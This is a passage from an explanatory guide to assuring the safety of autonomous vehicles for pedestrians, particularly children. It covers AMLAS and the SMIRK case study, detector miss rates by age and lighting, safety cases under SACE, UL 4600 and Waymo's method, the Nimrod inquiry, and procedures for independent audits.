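| Hazard analysis | Identify the danger and work out the speed, gap and delay | The calculation, its assumptions and the groups at risk |
| Data specification | Define the images needed: children of different heights, at night, partly hidden by different vehicles | The number of children in each combination, and checks on the labels |
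| Training | Choose a model and a detection threshold | A log of the versions tried and the reason for the choice |
| Component test | Measure how often the detector recognises the child within three images | Results on children it has never seen, separate from those for adults |
| Simulation | Vary the speed, gap, lighting and the child's movements | Collisions and impact speeds, and proof that the simulator is realistic |
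| Track and road test | Repeat selected cases with a child-sized dummy, then drive real streets | Track results to compare with the simulation, and records of close encounters |

Each row should refer to the one above it, so that an evaluator can trace a failed road test back to the hazard. Gava's *Final Report on the Impact of AI in System Engineering Choices*, written for the French research project PRISSMA, recommends including the exact configuration of the simulator or test track in this trail. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a fault lies in the car or in the equipment that tested it.

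The second row is where developers can most easily overlook a group of people. Gava observes that it is hard even to specify what a pedestrian is, and whether the word covers someone in a wheelchair. A detector learns from examples, so if the examples contain no wheelchair users, its working definition of a pedestrian leaves them out without anyone having discussed it.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

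AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for one machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. AMLAS suits components that learn from labelled examples before release. Language models are outside its main scope, and a safety case for the whole vehicle needs a wider argument.

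Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete worked example. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. Its development shows what happens at each of the six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team defines the component's role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian or brake for nothing. Its ODD is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.
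2. **Requirements.** The team translates the system's safety requirements into measurable ones for the component. SMIRK must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, for example, and must recognise them whatever their size or appearance. The team added the rules on size and appearance only after a formal inspection of the draft requirements.
3. **Data.** The team specifies data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and splits it into separate sets. SMIRK's data came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures. The developers trained on three figures and tested on two others. They held back the last three, a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker, for independent checks.
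4. **Learning.** The developers train the model and test it themselves. SMIRK's team set the detection threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections to about one per thousand images.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the model on data that has not influenced its training in any way. Engineers from a company that had taken no part in developing SMIRK's model led this work.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the component and tests the whole system. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, and avoided a collision in 23.

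Each stage produces its own argument and evidence, 34 documents or data sets in all. After a failure, the team goes back, perhaps to rewrite a requirement or collect more data.

To judge whether the data are "balanced" in the third stage, developers must decide what to balance them against. Borg and colleagues compared their data with Swedish statistics, in which people under 20 are 23% of the population, 27% of pedestrians in collisions and 12% of those killed. They roughly matched the share of deaths, so one figure in eight in their data was a child. Matching the share of collisions would have more than doubled that proportion.

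The independent tests also show how development can shift risk. SMIRK has a filter that rejects images unlike those it was trained on, which stops the car from braking for cones and other objects. With the filter on, the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 (0.2%) to 2,927 (3.2%). This is well below the 7% limit, but of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the boy and only 13 of the businesswoman. The filter had been trained on three figures in ordinary clothes, so the worker's outfit was probably too unfamiliar.

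SMIRK still braked in all four system tests with the construction worker, so missing a person in one image did not necessarily mean failing to brake for them. Even so, the filter that protects people in cars from needless braking made most of its mistakes on road workers, and these mistakes did not stop the overall figure from passing.

### Who detectors miss

Detectors trained on real streets have gaps too. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. They labelled 20,115 people by age, 16,070 by gender and 3,513 by skin tone. The table gives the average share of people the detectors missed.

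| Groups compared | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults / children | 18.8% / 41.3% | 37.7% / 63.2% |
| Male / female | 17.2% / 17.3% | 33.2% / 36.6% |
| Lighter skin / darker skin | 27.3% / 27.2% | 47.2% / 44.0% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, both by day and at night. Over all the images, the gap in miss rates was 20.1 percentage points, smaller than the gap by day (22.5) or at night (25.5). This happened because a larger share of children than adults appeared in the easier daytime images. A company that reported only the overall gap would understate the gap in both conditions.

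The night figures for children are imprecise because the sample is small. Only 591 of the people labelled by age were children, and the percentages imply that 71 of them appeared at night. Cascade R-CNN, one of the best detectors, missed 24 of those 71 (34%), compared with 7% of adults, but its true miss rate for children could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 45%. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. If so, adding more children to the training data might not be enough, and the car may also need a sharper camera or a lower speed.

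They also left out people who were very small in the image or largely hidden, so their results don't cover a child behind a parked car. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to covering that case. It tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities and recorded which parts of each body were hidden. At one common threshold, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of all pedestrians. Its miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible, but only about 2 points higher for a hidden eye. The knee result is more relevant to parked cars, which hide the lower body first. The detectors also tended to miss people seen from the side, which is how a driver sees most people crossing the road.

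Results for skin tone are inconsistent. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average, although three of their detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the detector did better on lighter-skinned people in well-lit images, and there was no significant difference in dim ones. After the researchers filtered the skin-tone labels, the detector did better on darker-skinned people by almost every measure. An evaluator should test the specific detector in the conditions where it will be used before assuming a gap in either direction.

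### From missed images to injuries

These three studies counted people in images, so they don't show that a gap in detection leads to a gap in injuries. A car takes many images of the same person, often uses other sensors, and may have plenty of time to react.

The gap in miss rates between children and adults can grow or shrink over successive images. At night, Cascade R-CNN misses 34% of children and 7% of adults. If its misses in successive images were independent, it would miss a child three times in a row 3.9% of the time and an adult 0.03% of the time, so the gap would grow from about fivefold to about a hundredfold. If whatever causes a miss in one image also causes a miss in the next two, the gap stays fivefold. If the car usually recognises both children and adults long before it has to brake, the gap may make little difference.

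Simulations can cover these later steps. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) recreated a test from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, in which a child runs out from behind parked cars. The simulated car could detect the child only 14% of the time, yet it avoided 66% of the collisions, which suggests that when the car sees the child matters more than how often. Adding a roadside sensor at either of two locations raised the share of collisions avoided to 100%.

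The car's response also matters. *VLM-VPI* (2026) simulated 60 encounters with children and counted how often the car came within two seconds of a collision. This happened ten times with a controller that treated all pedestrians alike, and four times with one that left a larger safety margin for children. Both had a false-negative rate of 3 in 40. Careful driving can therefore compensate for some weakness in perception, provided the car can tell that the person is a child.

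### Whether the simulation is realistic

Testing how a car responds to a child running into its path would be too dangerous with real children, so much of the evidence has to come from simulation. To validate the simulation, engineers repeat a sample of its tests on a track, or reconstruct encounters recorded on the road, and compare the results. In the Tempe case, Thatcham Research's track test supported Volvo's simulation.

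The comparison should cover each important condition separately. Suppose the robotaxi brakes for a child at night after 0.3 seconds in simulation but 0.6 seconds on the track. By the earlier formula, the highest safe speed falls from 22 mph to about 13 mph, so the 20 mph limit is no longer safe. If the simulator is accurate for adults and for daylight, an average over all the tests could make this error look minor.

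Engineers also have to show that the scenarios cover the ODD. SMIRK's team identified 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, angle and type of pedestrian, then chose 25 that included every possible pair of values. This requires far fewer tests, but it can miss failures that occur only when three conditions are combined, such as a child, a parked car and darkness.

Simulated sensors and simulated pedestrians both introduce errors. A simulated camera may leave out glare, dirt or blur, and tests in the simulator will not reveal this if the detector was trained on data from the same simulator, as SMIRK's was. SMIRK's pedestrians walk or run in a straight line at a constant speed, while real children stop, turn round and go back for a ball. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data is particularly weak on objects other than pedestrians. They used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders,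 but a real street has posters, statues and shop dummies.

Some errors appear only on real hardware. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris. The arm had to meet 20 requirements, and experiments on a physical test bed exposed problems with some that it had seemed to satisfy in simulation.

### Choosing the next test

Even a fast simulator cannot run every combination, so some engineers use earlier results to choose the next test. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to ethical questions, where people may disagree about which outcome is worse.

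Their method uses two statistical models. One predicts the measurable outcomes *y* of a scenario *x*, such as the damage a fire would do. The other predicts how a stakeholder would judge those outcomes, and it learns from pairs of outcomes by being told which the stakeholder prefers. Both models also estimate their own uncertainty. After each round, the program looks for the scenarios with the highest value of

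$$V(x) = I_{\text{outcome}} + \mathbb{E}\left[I_{\text{judgement}} + S\right]$$

The two *I* terms are the expected information gained from the test about the outcomes and about the stakeholder's judgement, and *S* is the predicted preference score. The program therefore favours scenarios that are uncertain and match what the stakeholder cares about.

Parashar and colleagues tested this mainly on a power grid and a simulated firefighting drone. For the drone, the program varied the positions of buildings and the density of trees, and searched for scenarios with a high risk of chemical damage and spreading fire. It produced up to twice as many of the best test cases as the alternatives and covered the range of scenarios 1.25 times as well. Its advantage was largest when it had many settings to vary. On a small power grid, a simpler method with a single model also beat random choice, but it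 failed on a larger grid with 40 settings.

In the main experiments, the stakeholder was a language model, GPT-4o, given written instructions about what to prefer. The researchers scored the results with formulas they wrote to match those instructions. The experiments therefore show that the program finds what it is set up to look for, but not whether residents would agree with the instructions. The method also assumes that the team knows every relevant outcome beforehand. If nobody has listed near misses with wheelchair users as an outcome, the program will not search for them.

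For the robotaxi, this kind of search could find the combination of street, lighting and clothing that is most dangerous for a child. But the tests it selects are deliberately unusual, so their failure rate doesn't indicate how often the robotaxi would fail in service. The company needs a separate, representative set of tests to estimate that.

### The release decision

Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to put the car on the road. An evaluator should ask for five things.

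| Ask to see | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Pass criteria, dated before the tests | A limit that changed after the results came in |
| Results for each group and condition, with the number of tests | A single average for everybody |
| Every failure the company waived, with the reason, the approver and an expiry date | The same waiver renewed at each release |
| Objections from engineers and testers, with the replies | No recorded objection in years |
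| The operator's tasks now, beside those in the hazard analysis | A failed test "fixed" by telling the operator to watch more closely |

Even a careful, open project can have an unclear criterion. SMIRK's requirements set a 1% limit on the share of sequences in which the detector misses a pedestrian in more than one of five consecutive images, but the results tables use a 3% limit. In the independent test, with the filter on, the figure was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. This may be an editing mistake, but an evaluator who found the same discrepancy in a company's files should ask which limit came first and who changed it. A change can be legitimate if the original limit was wrong, as long as the company records the reason and repeats the test on new data.

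Test scenarios can leak into training if they are copied into the training data. Splitting neighbouring frames of the same video between the training and test sets has nearly the same effect because the frames are almost identical, so SMIRK's team kept them together. The Safety Critical Systems Club allows independent verification data to overlap with the developers' data, so an evaluator should find out how much of it overlaps.

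Reusing a test causes a subtler leak. Suppose an inadequate detector has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team runs the same test after each of ten small changes, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. The evaluator should therefore ask how many versions the team tested, as well as how the last one did.

An average can hide a failure. If children at night make up 1% of the test encounters, a car that recognises 80% of them and 99.5% of everyone else scores 99.3% overall. Running too few tests can also hide a failure. SMIRK passed all four of its braking tests with a child, but a system that fails half the time would pass four in a row one time in sixteen. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails fewer than 1% of such tests, a company needs it to pass about 300 representative tests without a failure.

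A waiver for a failed test should come with a restriction that protects the people affected. If a robotaxi fails a nighttime test involving a child, the company might limit it to daytime use until engineers fix the problem. Arguing that children are rarely out at night is a weaker justification for a waiver, because it leaves the few who are out unprotected. Evaluators should also speak to testers privately, since testers who fear retaliation may not put their objections in writing.

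Changes to the operator's role are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. When Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, every earlier result that relied on two people needed to be rechecked. A robotaxi company would also need to recheck its results if it passed its tests with one remote assistant for every 20 cars and then launched with one for every 40.

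## Joining the evidence in a safety case

By the time a robotaxi is ready for release, its developer may have thousands of pages of hazard analyses, test results and simulation logs. A safety case connects them in an argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops for children at night". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as a report of track tests. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence justifies believing the claim.

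The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to neglect. If a car stopped in all 300 of its track tests, that is strong evidence that it will stop on the track, but somebody still has to explain why it would also stop on a real street.

Engineers usually split a large claim into smaller ones until a document can support each one directly. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has different symbols for claims, evidence, the reasoning that links them, and the conditions under which a claim holds.

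### A claim about pedestrians

The imaginary robotaxi from the previous section passes parked cars at up to 20 mph and has to recognise a child within 0.3 seconds. Its operational design domain (ODD) excludes heavy rain. One possible claim is that, within its ODD, the robotaxi exposes pedestrians to no more risk than a careful human driver would. This claim depends on at least six smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Stage | Evidence | What would defeat it |
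|---|---|---|---|
| The team has found the ways the car could injure pedestrians | Design | Hazard analysis and decision register | A hazard nobody listed, such as a person lying in the road |
| The car drives slowly enough to stop for a running child | Design | Calculation of speed, gap and braking | Brakes that manage only 5 m/s² on a wet road |
| The car recognises people within 0.3 seconds | Development | Detector tests, separated by age, lighting and clothing | Test images that are nearly identical to the training images |
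| In the same encounters, the car injures no more pedestrians than a careful driver would | Development | Simulation, checked on a track | Simulated pedestrians who behave unrealistically |
| Encounters on real streets resemble those in the tests | Deployment | Records from supervised trials, then from service | Streets with far more children than the tests assumed |
| The car stops safely when conditions leave its ODD | Development and deployment | Tests at the edge of the ODD and service records | A sensor that underestimates the rain |

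In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a fact that would make an argument fail. A wet road is a defeater for the argument that a 20 mph limit is safe. By the formula in the previous section, braking at 5 m/s² instead of 7 lowers the highest safe speed from 22 mph to about 16 mph. The company could lower the limit on wet roads or restrict the claim to dry roads.

The mix of people on the street is harder to check. Suppose simulation gives these injury counts per 10,000 encounters in which a pedestrian steps into the car's path.

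| | Share of encounters | Robotaxi | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90% | 4 | 8 |
| Children | 10% | 14 | 8 |
| All pedestrians | 100% | 5 | 8 |

The claim is true as worded, because the robotaxi injures 5 pedestrians and the careful driver 8. But if *c* is the share of encounters that involve children, the robotaxi injures 4 + 10*c* pedestrians, which is more than 8 when *c* is above 40%. Outside a school in the afternoon, the claim could be false even though the car and its software haven't changed.

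### York's SACE guidance

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such an argument while developing the system. The method has eight stages, each ending with an argument template that the developer fills in with its own documents. The developer can switch to AMLAS for components that use machine learning.

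The developer starts by describing the operating context: what the system does by itself, where it does it and which situations it will meet. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area, Hawkins and colleagues would list children and adults separately, because a description that lists only "people" may miss differences between them that affect safety. In the pedestrian example, this step is the first chance to notice that children need their own evidence.

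In the second stage, analysts look for hazardous scenarios. They find each point where the system makes a decision, then compare what is there, what the system perceives and what it might do. A car at a roundabout may pull out because it hasn't detected a cyclist, or it may stop for a cyclist who isn't there and be hit by the car behind. The severity depends on who is involved. A robot that would bruise an adult might break a small child's bones.

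The third stage produces a safe operating concept, which sets out how the whole system must behave to handle those scenarios. It can include stricter operating limits that apply after a fault. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might use its short-range sensors to take passengers to a safe place at low speed.

Engineers then translate these rules into requirements for each subsystem and component, and have to preserve the intent of the rules at every step. For example, "stop for a child" might become "recognise 99% of pedestrians within three images", but a detector could meet that requirement while missing a large share of children.

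In the fifth stage, engineers record and justify their main design decisions, and someone independent reviews them. For a high-risk system, the reviewer may need to come from another organisation. The sixth stage deals with dangers that the design creates even if it meets every requirement. In one example, a shuttle's cameras work badly when the sun is low and bright, so it may drive too close to the footpath.

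The seventh stage covers operation outside the ODD. The system has to detect the boundary, cross it safely and follow a strategy that keeps risk low outside it. It may have to detect the boundary indirectly, as when a car uses its windscreen-wiper sensor and treats rain heavy enough to trigger fast wiping as its limit. Handing control to a person is not necessarily safe, since drivers can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily again.

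The developer also records which risks each group of stakeholders is prepared to accept. Hawkins and colleagues point out that passengers and other road users bear the risk from a car, but automotive engineers usually decide whether it is acceptable. They want developers to document and communicate the basis for that decision. This would help an evaluator, but people who have been told about a risk have not necessarily agreed to it.

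In the last step, verification, the developer can use tests, simulation or mathematical proof, and has to justify why the chosen evidence covers the requirements, the ODD and rare but dangerous events. A proof covers every case in a model of the system, but the model may omit something important about the street.

SACE covers only the work before deployment. It takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so a developer could complete all eight stages with a definition that considers only total injuries. An ethical argument such as PRAISE could supply a better one. Hawkins and colleagues describe how difficult it is to define the term. When the UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three standards for automated cars, including "as safe as a competent and careful driver", none won a majority.

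### UL 4600 and Waymo's approach

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case built on claims and listed many topics to consider. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

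The standard does not prescribe a technology or a set of tests. "We're not standardizing the product," the safety engineer Philip Koopman said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The third edition's scope, published by GlobalSpec, calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and developers are expected to add topics that matter in their own ODD. A company could therefore address every listed topic and still have an inadequate safety case.

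Outsiders may learn little from an assessment under UL 4600. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, while the developer's own experts assess its technical substance. The assessor's report states how well the safety case meets the standard but does not reveal what the safety case contains, and the developer need not publish it.

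Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the full case. The case's top claim is that the robotaxi service poses no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into those built into the vehicle, such as blind spots; those in its driving, such as passing too close to people; and those in running the service, such as an intruder getting into the car. For each method of checking safety, Waymo has to argue that the pass criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it.

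*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for release. One compares the car's ability to avoid collisions with that of a benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive human driver, similar to the careful driver in the pedestrian claim. Another covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. It could reveal a danger to pedestrians that a total would hide, but the published wording does not require separate results for children.

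No single criterion takes priority over the rest. Specialists report on each one, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also release the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage between cities. These choices also affect who bears the risk, because people in a city with more robotaxi miles encounter the cars more often.

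| | Requires | Leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SACE | Eight connected stages, with specified documents for each | The definition of "sufficiently safe" and safety management after release |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that addresses long lists of topics | The technology, the layout of the argument and whether to publish it |
| Waymo | Twelve criteria with targets fixed before each evaluation | The targets, which Waymo sets for itself |

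The 2025 paper contains no numerical targets, so readers can see what Waymo measures but not what result it considers good enough. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use, and then on minimum benchmarks. Until they do, a company could follow any of the three approaches and leave the higher risk to children out of its claims.

### When the design, software or streets change

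Some developers write the safety case at the end, as a summary of work they have already done. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, consider this habit widespread in the car industry and warn that it produces an argument built around whatever evidence happens to exist. They propose developing the argument and the vehicle together, in three phases:

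1. **Baselining:** the team adopts a general template for the argument.
2. **Evolution:** the team adapts the template to its vehicle by filling in details, deleting parts that don't apply and adding missing claims.
3. **Continuous maintenance:** after release, the team revises the argument when new evidence, rules or safety measures call for it.

Their case study is a hypothetical automated truck that carries goods between depots and cannot handle heavy snow. The main claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. The template supports this with two claims, that the truck measures the conditions correctly and that it recognises when they exceed its limits. But a truck could recognise heavy snow and keep driving, so the researchers add a third claim, that the truck responds with a manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state. They would also correct the template,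 since other automated vehicles need this claim too.

In service, the company would track how often the truck fails to notice heavy snow, an example of a safety performance indicator. If the rate exceeded the limit, the company might find that it had set the limit badly. If instead the danger were real, it might change the sensors or restrict the truck's routes, then revise the safety argument to match. Loba and colleagues did not test whether their method finds more gaps than an ordinary review.

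Different changes affect different parts of the pedestrian argument.

| Change | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Engineers mount the camera higher | Whether there is a new blind spot, how quickly the car recognises people of different heights, and the comparison with a careful driver |
| A software update raises the detection threshold | Recognition of each group, and the comparison with a careful driver |
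| The service expands to streets around a school | The mix of encounters, the list of hazards, and the comparison with a careful driver |

The company does not have to redo everything. For example, a higher camera does not change the braking calculation if the car still reacts within 0.3 seconds. But engineers can safely reuse a result only if they recorded which assumptions it depends on.

Several changes may also happen at once. A letter from Waymo to a California regulator describes a November 2025 approval to expand into areas including San Diego and Sacramento and to deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai. To use results from an older vehicle in the original cities, a company in this position has to argue that the new vehicle performs at least as well and that the new streets are similar enough. It also has to check the new vehicle and the new streets together, since a sensor that worked well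 in one city may perform poorly in the weather or road layout of another.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

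Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. People could have found these gaps, but a large, official-looking document made it easier to believe that someone had done the work.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, believes that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake. According to Favarò and colleagues, critics like her worry that people writing a safety case collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached, and that a neat tree of claims reinforces the bias. An engineer who has to show that a car is safe may stop after finding enough support, whereas one who has to find ways it could kill someone has a reason to keep looking. Favarò and colleagues themselves acknowledge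 that a well-made argument does not imply a good automated driving system.

Attaching probabilities to an argument can make it look more certain than it is. Suppose engineers are 95% confident in each of the six supporting claims about pedestrians, and the main claim needs all six to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or 74%. If they are all true or all false together, the probability is 95%, and in the worst case it is 70%. The engineers rarely know which case applies, and the original 95% may be little more than a guess.

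Leaving out a claim also raises the calculated probability. If the team forgets the claim about rain, the result for independent claims rises from 74% to 77%, although the argument has become worse. Probabilities are more useful for things that engineers can count, such as failures in representative braking tests. Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to add up all the different risks of an automated driving system fully quantitatively. Waymo therefore combines measurements with expert judgement, which avoids false precision but is harder for an outsider to check.

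### Recorded doubts and independent challenge

Waymo tries to counter bias by recording doubts in the safety case. Its template has columns for each argument's limitations and for counter-arguments, where the authors must name an alternative and explain why they rejected it. For the claim that real encounters resemble the tests, the limitation might be that all the records come from school holidays. The counter-argument might be that the company should collect term-time records before launching. If the authors rejected this only because it would delay the launch, an evaluator could see how weak their reason was.

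Waymo also divides the work on its safety case among different people within the company. Safety experts who did not develop the checking methods write the case, the people who run those methods correct factual errors, and another reviewer looks for bias. Waymo (2025) reported that an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, reviewed its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the safety case programme follows an industry guideline and an international standard. The audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case, so it is only indirect evidence that the cars are safe.

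There is little evidence about how well these remedies work. Neither of Waymo's papers gives an example of a counter-argument that changed a decision. The pedestrian-braking project SMIRK is mildly encouraging, because the inspection of its draft requirements and its independent tests both revealed problems. The Nimrod is a warning, because Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on its safety case, the defence company QinetiQ, had also failed to do its job properly.

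A company could test its reviewers by removing an important piece of evidence from a copy of the safety case, or inserting a false assumption, and counting how many reviewers notice.

### Claims that name the groups exposed

Even a truthful, well-reviewed safety case can fail to show who bears the risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds up the risk from every scenario in the ODD, so a claim based on that total doesn't show how the risk is divided among people.

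Separating injuries by severity doesn't solve the problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) requires a system to have lower injury rates than human drivers at each of several levels of severity, but it still combines the people inside and outside the car. It also excludes collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. This is reasonable when a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi, but the exclusion could also apply when a car hits a pedestrian who is crossing illegally. Whether the car could have stopped depends partly on how fast its designers let it go. A faster car would be unable to prevent more of these collisions, so the rule would exclude more of them from its record.

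*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined one UN and one EU regulation and found that both use human driving as their baseline but leave unclear how manufacturers should address anything beyond net accident statistics.

The remedy is to make a separate claim for each group that the evaluator identified before seeing the results. In the pedestrian example, the claim about adults succeeds, with 4 injuries against a careful driver's 8, but the claim about children fails, with 14 against 8. Keeping the robotaxi away from schools would improve the average for all pedestrians because the car would meet fewer children, but any child it still met would face the same danger. To make the claim about children true, the company would have to make the car safer around them, perhaps with a lower speed or a better sensor.

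## Auditing the developer and what the law requires

A company that claims its robotaxi is safe for both adults and children needs an outside auditor to check both claims. An auditor who can only watch the car drive will learn less than one who can also inspect its software, read the decision register and talk to the engineers. Many governments are now giving regulators more of this access, but few require them to use it to find out who bears the risk.

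### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and observes outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the system's internals, such as the weights of a neural network. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, including documentation, data and internal test results. The paper is about AI systems in general, but the distinction also applies to Uber's test car in Tempe.

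| Access | What an auditor could have established | What would have stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The car reacts late to a person pushing a bicycle | Whether the sensors, the labels or the braking rule caused the delay |
| Internals | The one-second wait, the jerk limit and the discarded movement history | Why Uber chose them and whether anyone objected |
| Design records and interviews | The worry about false alarms, the alternatives and the person who approved the rule | Whether the software matches the records |

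Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access cannot study a system's components separately and get little help in finding the cause of a failure. In the pedestrian-braking project SMIRK, for example, testers could trace most of the missed images of the construction worker to the filter because they could switch the filter off. An outsider testing only the finished system would have seen that it often missed him but could not have told why.

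Access to internals also speeds up the search for failures. Suppose an auditor wants to find the smallest change to an image that makes a detector miss a child. With access to the network, one calculation gives the gradient, which shows how the detector's score responds to small changes in every part of the image. An auditor who sees only the scores can estimate the gradient by altering one value at a time, but a colour image of a million pixels has three million values, so a full estimate takes about three million queries. Other methods need fewer queries but give rougher estimates.

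Even complete access to the software may not reveal a design decision. GlobalAutoRegs lists a paper on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, that Japan presented to the UN's working group on automated driving in October 2026. Japan is concerned, among other things, that it is hard to see how these systems decide and to find the root cause of an accident. In such a car, an auditor may find no detection threshold or jerk limit. The best evidence of the engineers' choices is then the record of which data they trained the model on and which behaviour they rewarded.

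### Auditors inside and outside the company

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit procedure for auditors who work for the developer. The auditors first define the scope of the audit and the possible harms. They then identify the people who build the system or are affected by it, collect documents from the product team, test the system, and weigh the results against the company's stated principles. The output includes a design history file, a record of how the system was developed, which is an idea taken from the medical device industry. The file would serve much the same purpose as a decision register. The paper's worked example is an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, so it doesn't show how many problems the procedure would catch in a real company.

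Internal auditors can examine a design while it is still easy to change, whereas external auditors usually arrive after launch. But internal auditors may share their colleagues' assumptions, and their careers depend on managers who may want to launch on time.

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) argues for outside auditors and proposes three measures for highly automated systems: risk assessments before deployment, audit trails of what the system does in operation, and checks that it obeys the law wherever it runs. An audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder, lets investigators reconstruct an accident without relying on the developer's account. It doesn't record how the developer made design decisions, such as the choice of a car's braking rule, so an outside auditor also needs the internal auditors' files.

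### Money, secrecy and the power to stop a launch

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too much. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

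Re-measuring smoke is easier than re-checking a safety argument, so the same reforms might achieve less for robotaxis. A regulator could still try them all by assigning the auditor from an approved list, collecting the fee from the developer and having a second auditor repeat part of the work.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and giving an auditor a detector's weights creates another copy that someone could steal. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or run their tests through an interface that doesn't give them the model itself. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding results, because a competitor can't learn how to build a robotaxi from its injury figures. A company can publish those figures for each group, including children, and still keep its code confidential.

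An audit has more influence if the auditor can stop a launch. Internal auditors can usually only advise the managers who make the decision. A private certifier can refuse a certificate, but the company can launch without one if the law doesn't require it. A government approval authority can keep a car off the market. Whoever does the audit, the developer should agree in writing beforehand which findings will block a release and who can overrule them.

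### An audit procedure

Suppose a robotaxi company has 200 entries in its decision register. An auditor with a few weeks could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the entries.** The auditor takes every decision that increased the risk to people outside the car, plus a random sample of the rest. The company has no say in the selection.
2. **Trace each entry to its evidence.** The auditor finds the test behind each assumption, checks which software version the engineers tested, and compares the result with data from service.
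3. **Work backwards from incidents.** The auditor picks some injuries and near misses and looks for the decisions that contributed to them. If the register has no entry for such a decision, it is incomplete.
4. **Interview the people who disagreed.** These may be engineers who objected, testers who failed a version the company later released, or staff who have left. The auditor speaks to them without their managers.
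5. **Check what changed.** For every objection and bad result, the auditor looks for a new setting, a new restriction or a written reason for leaving things as they were.

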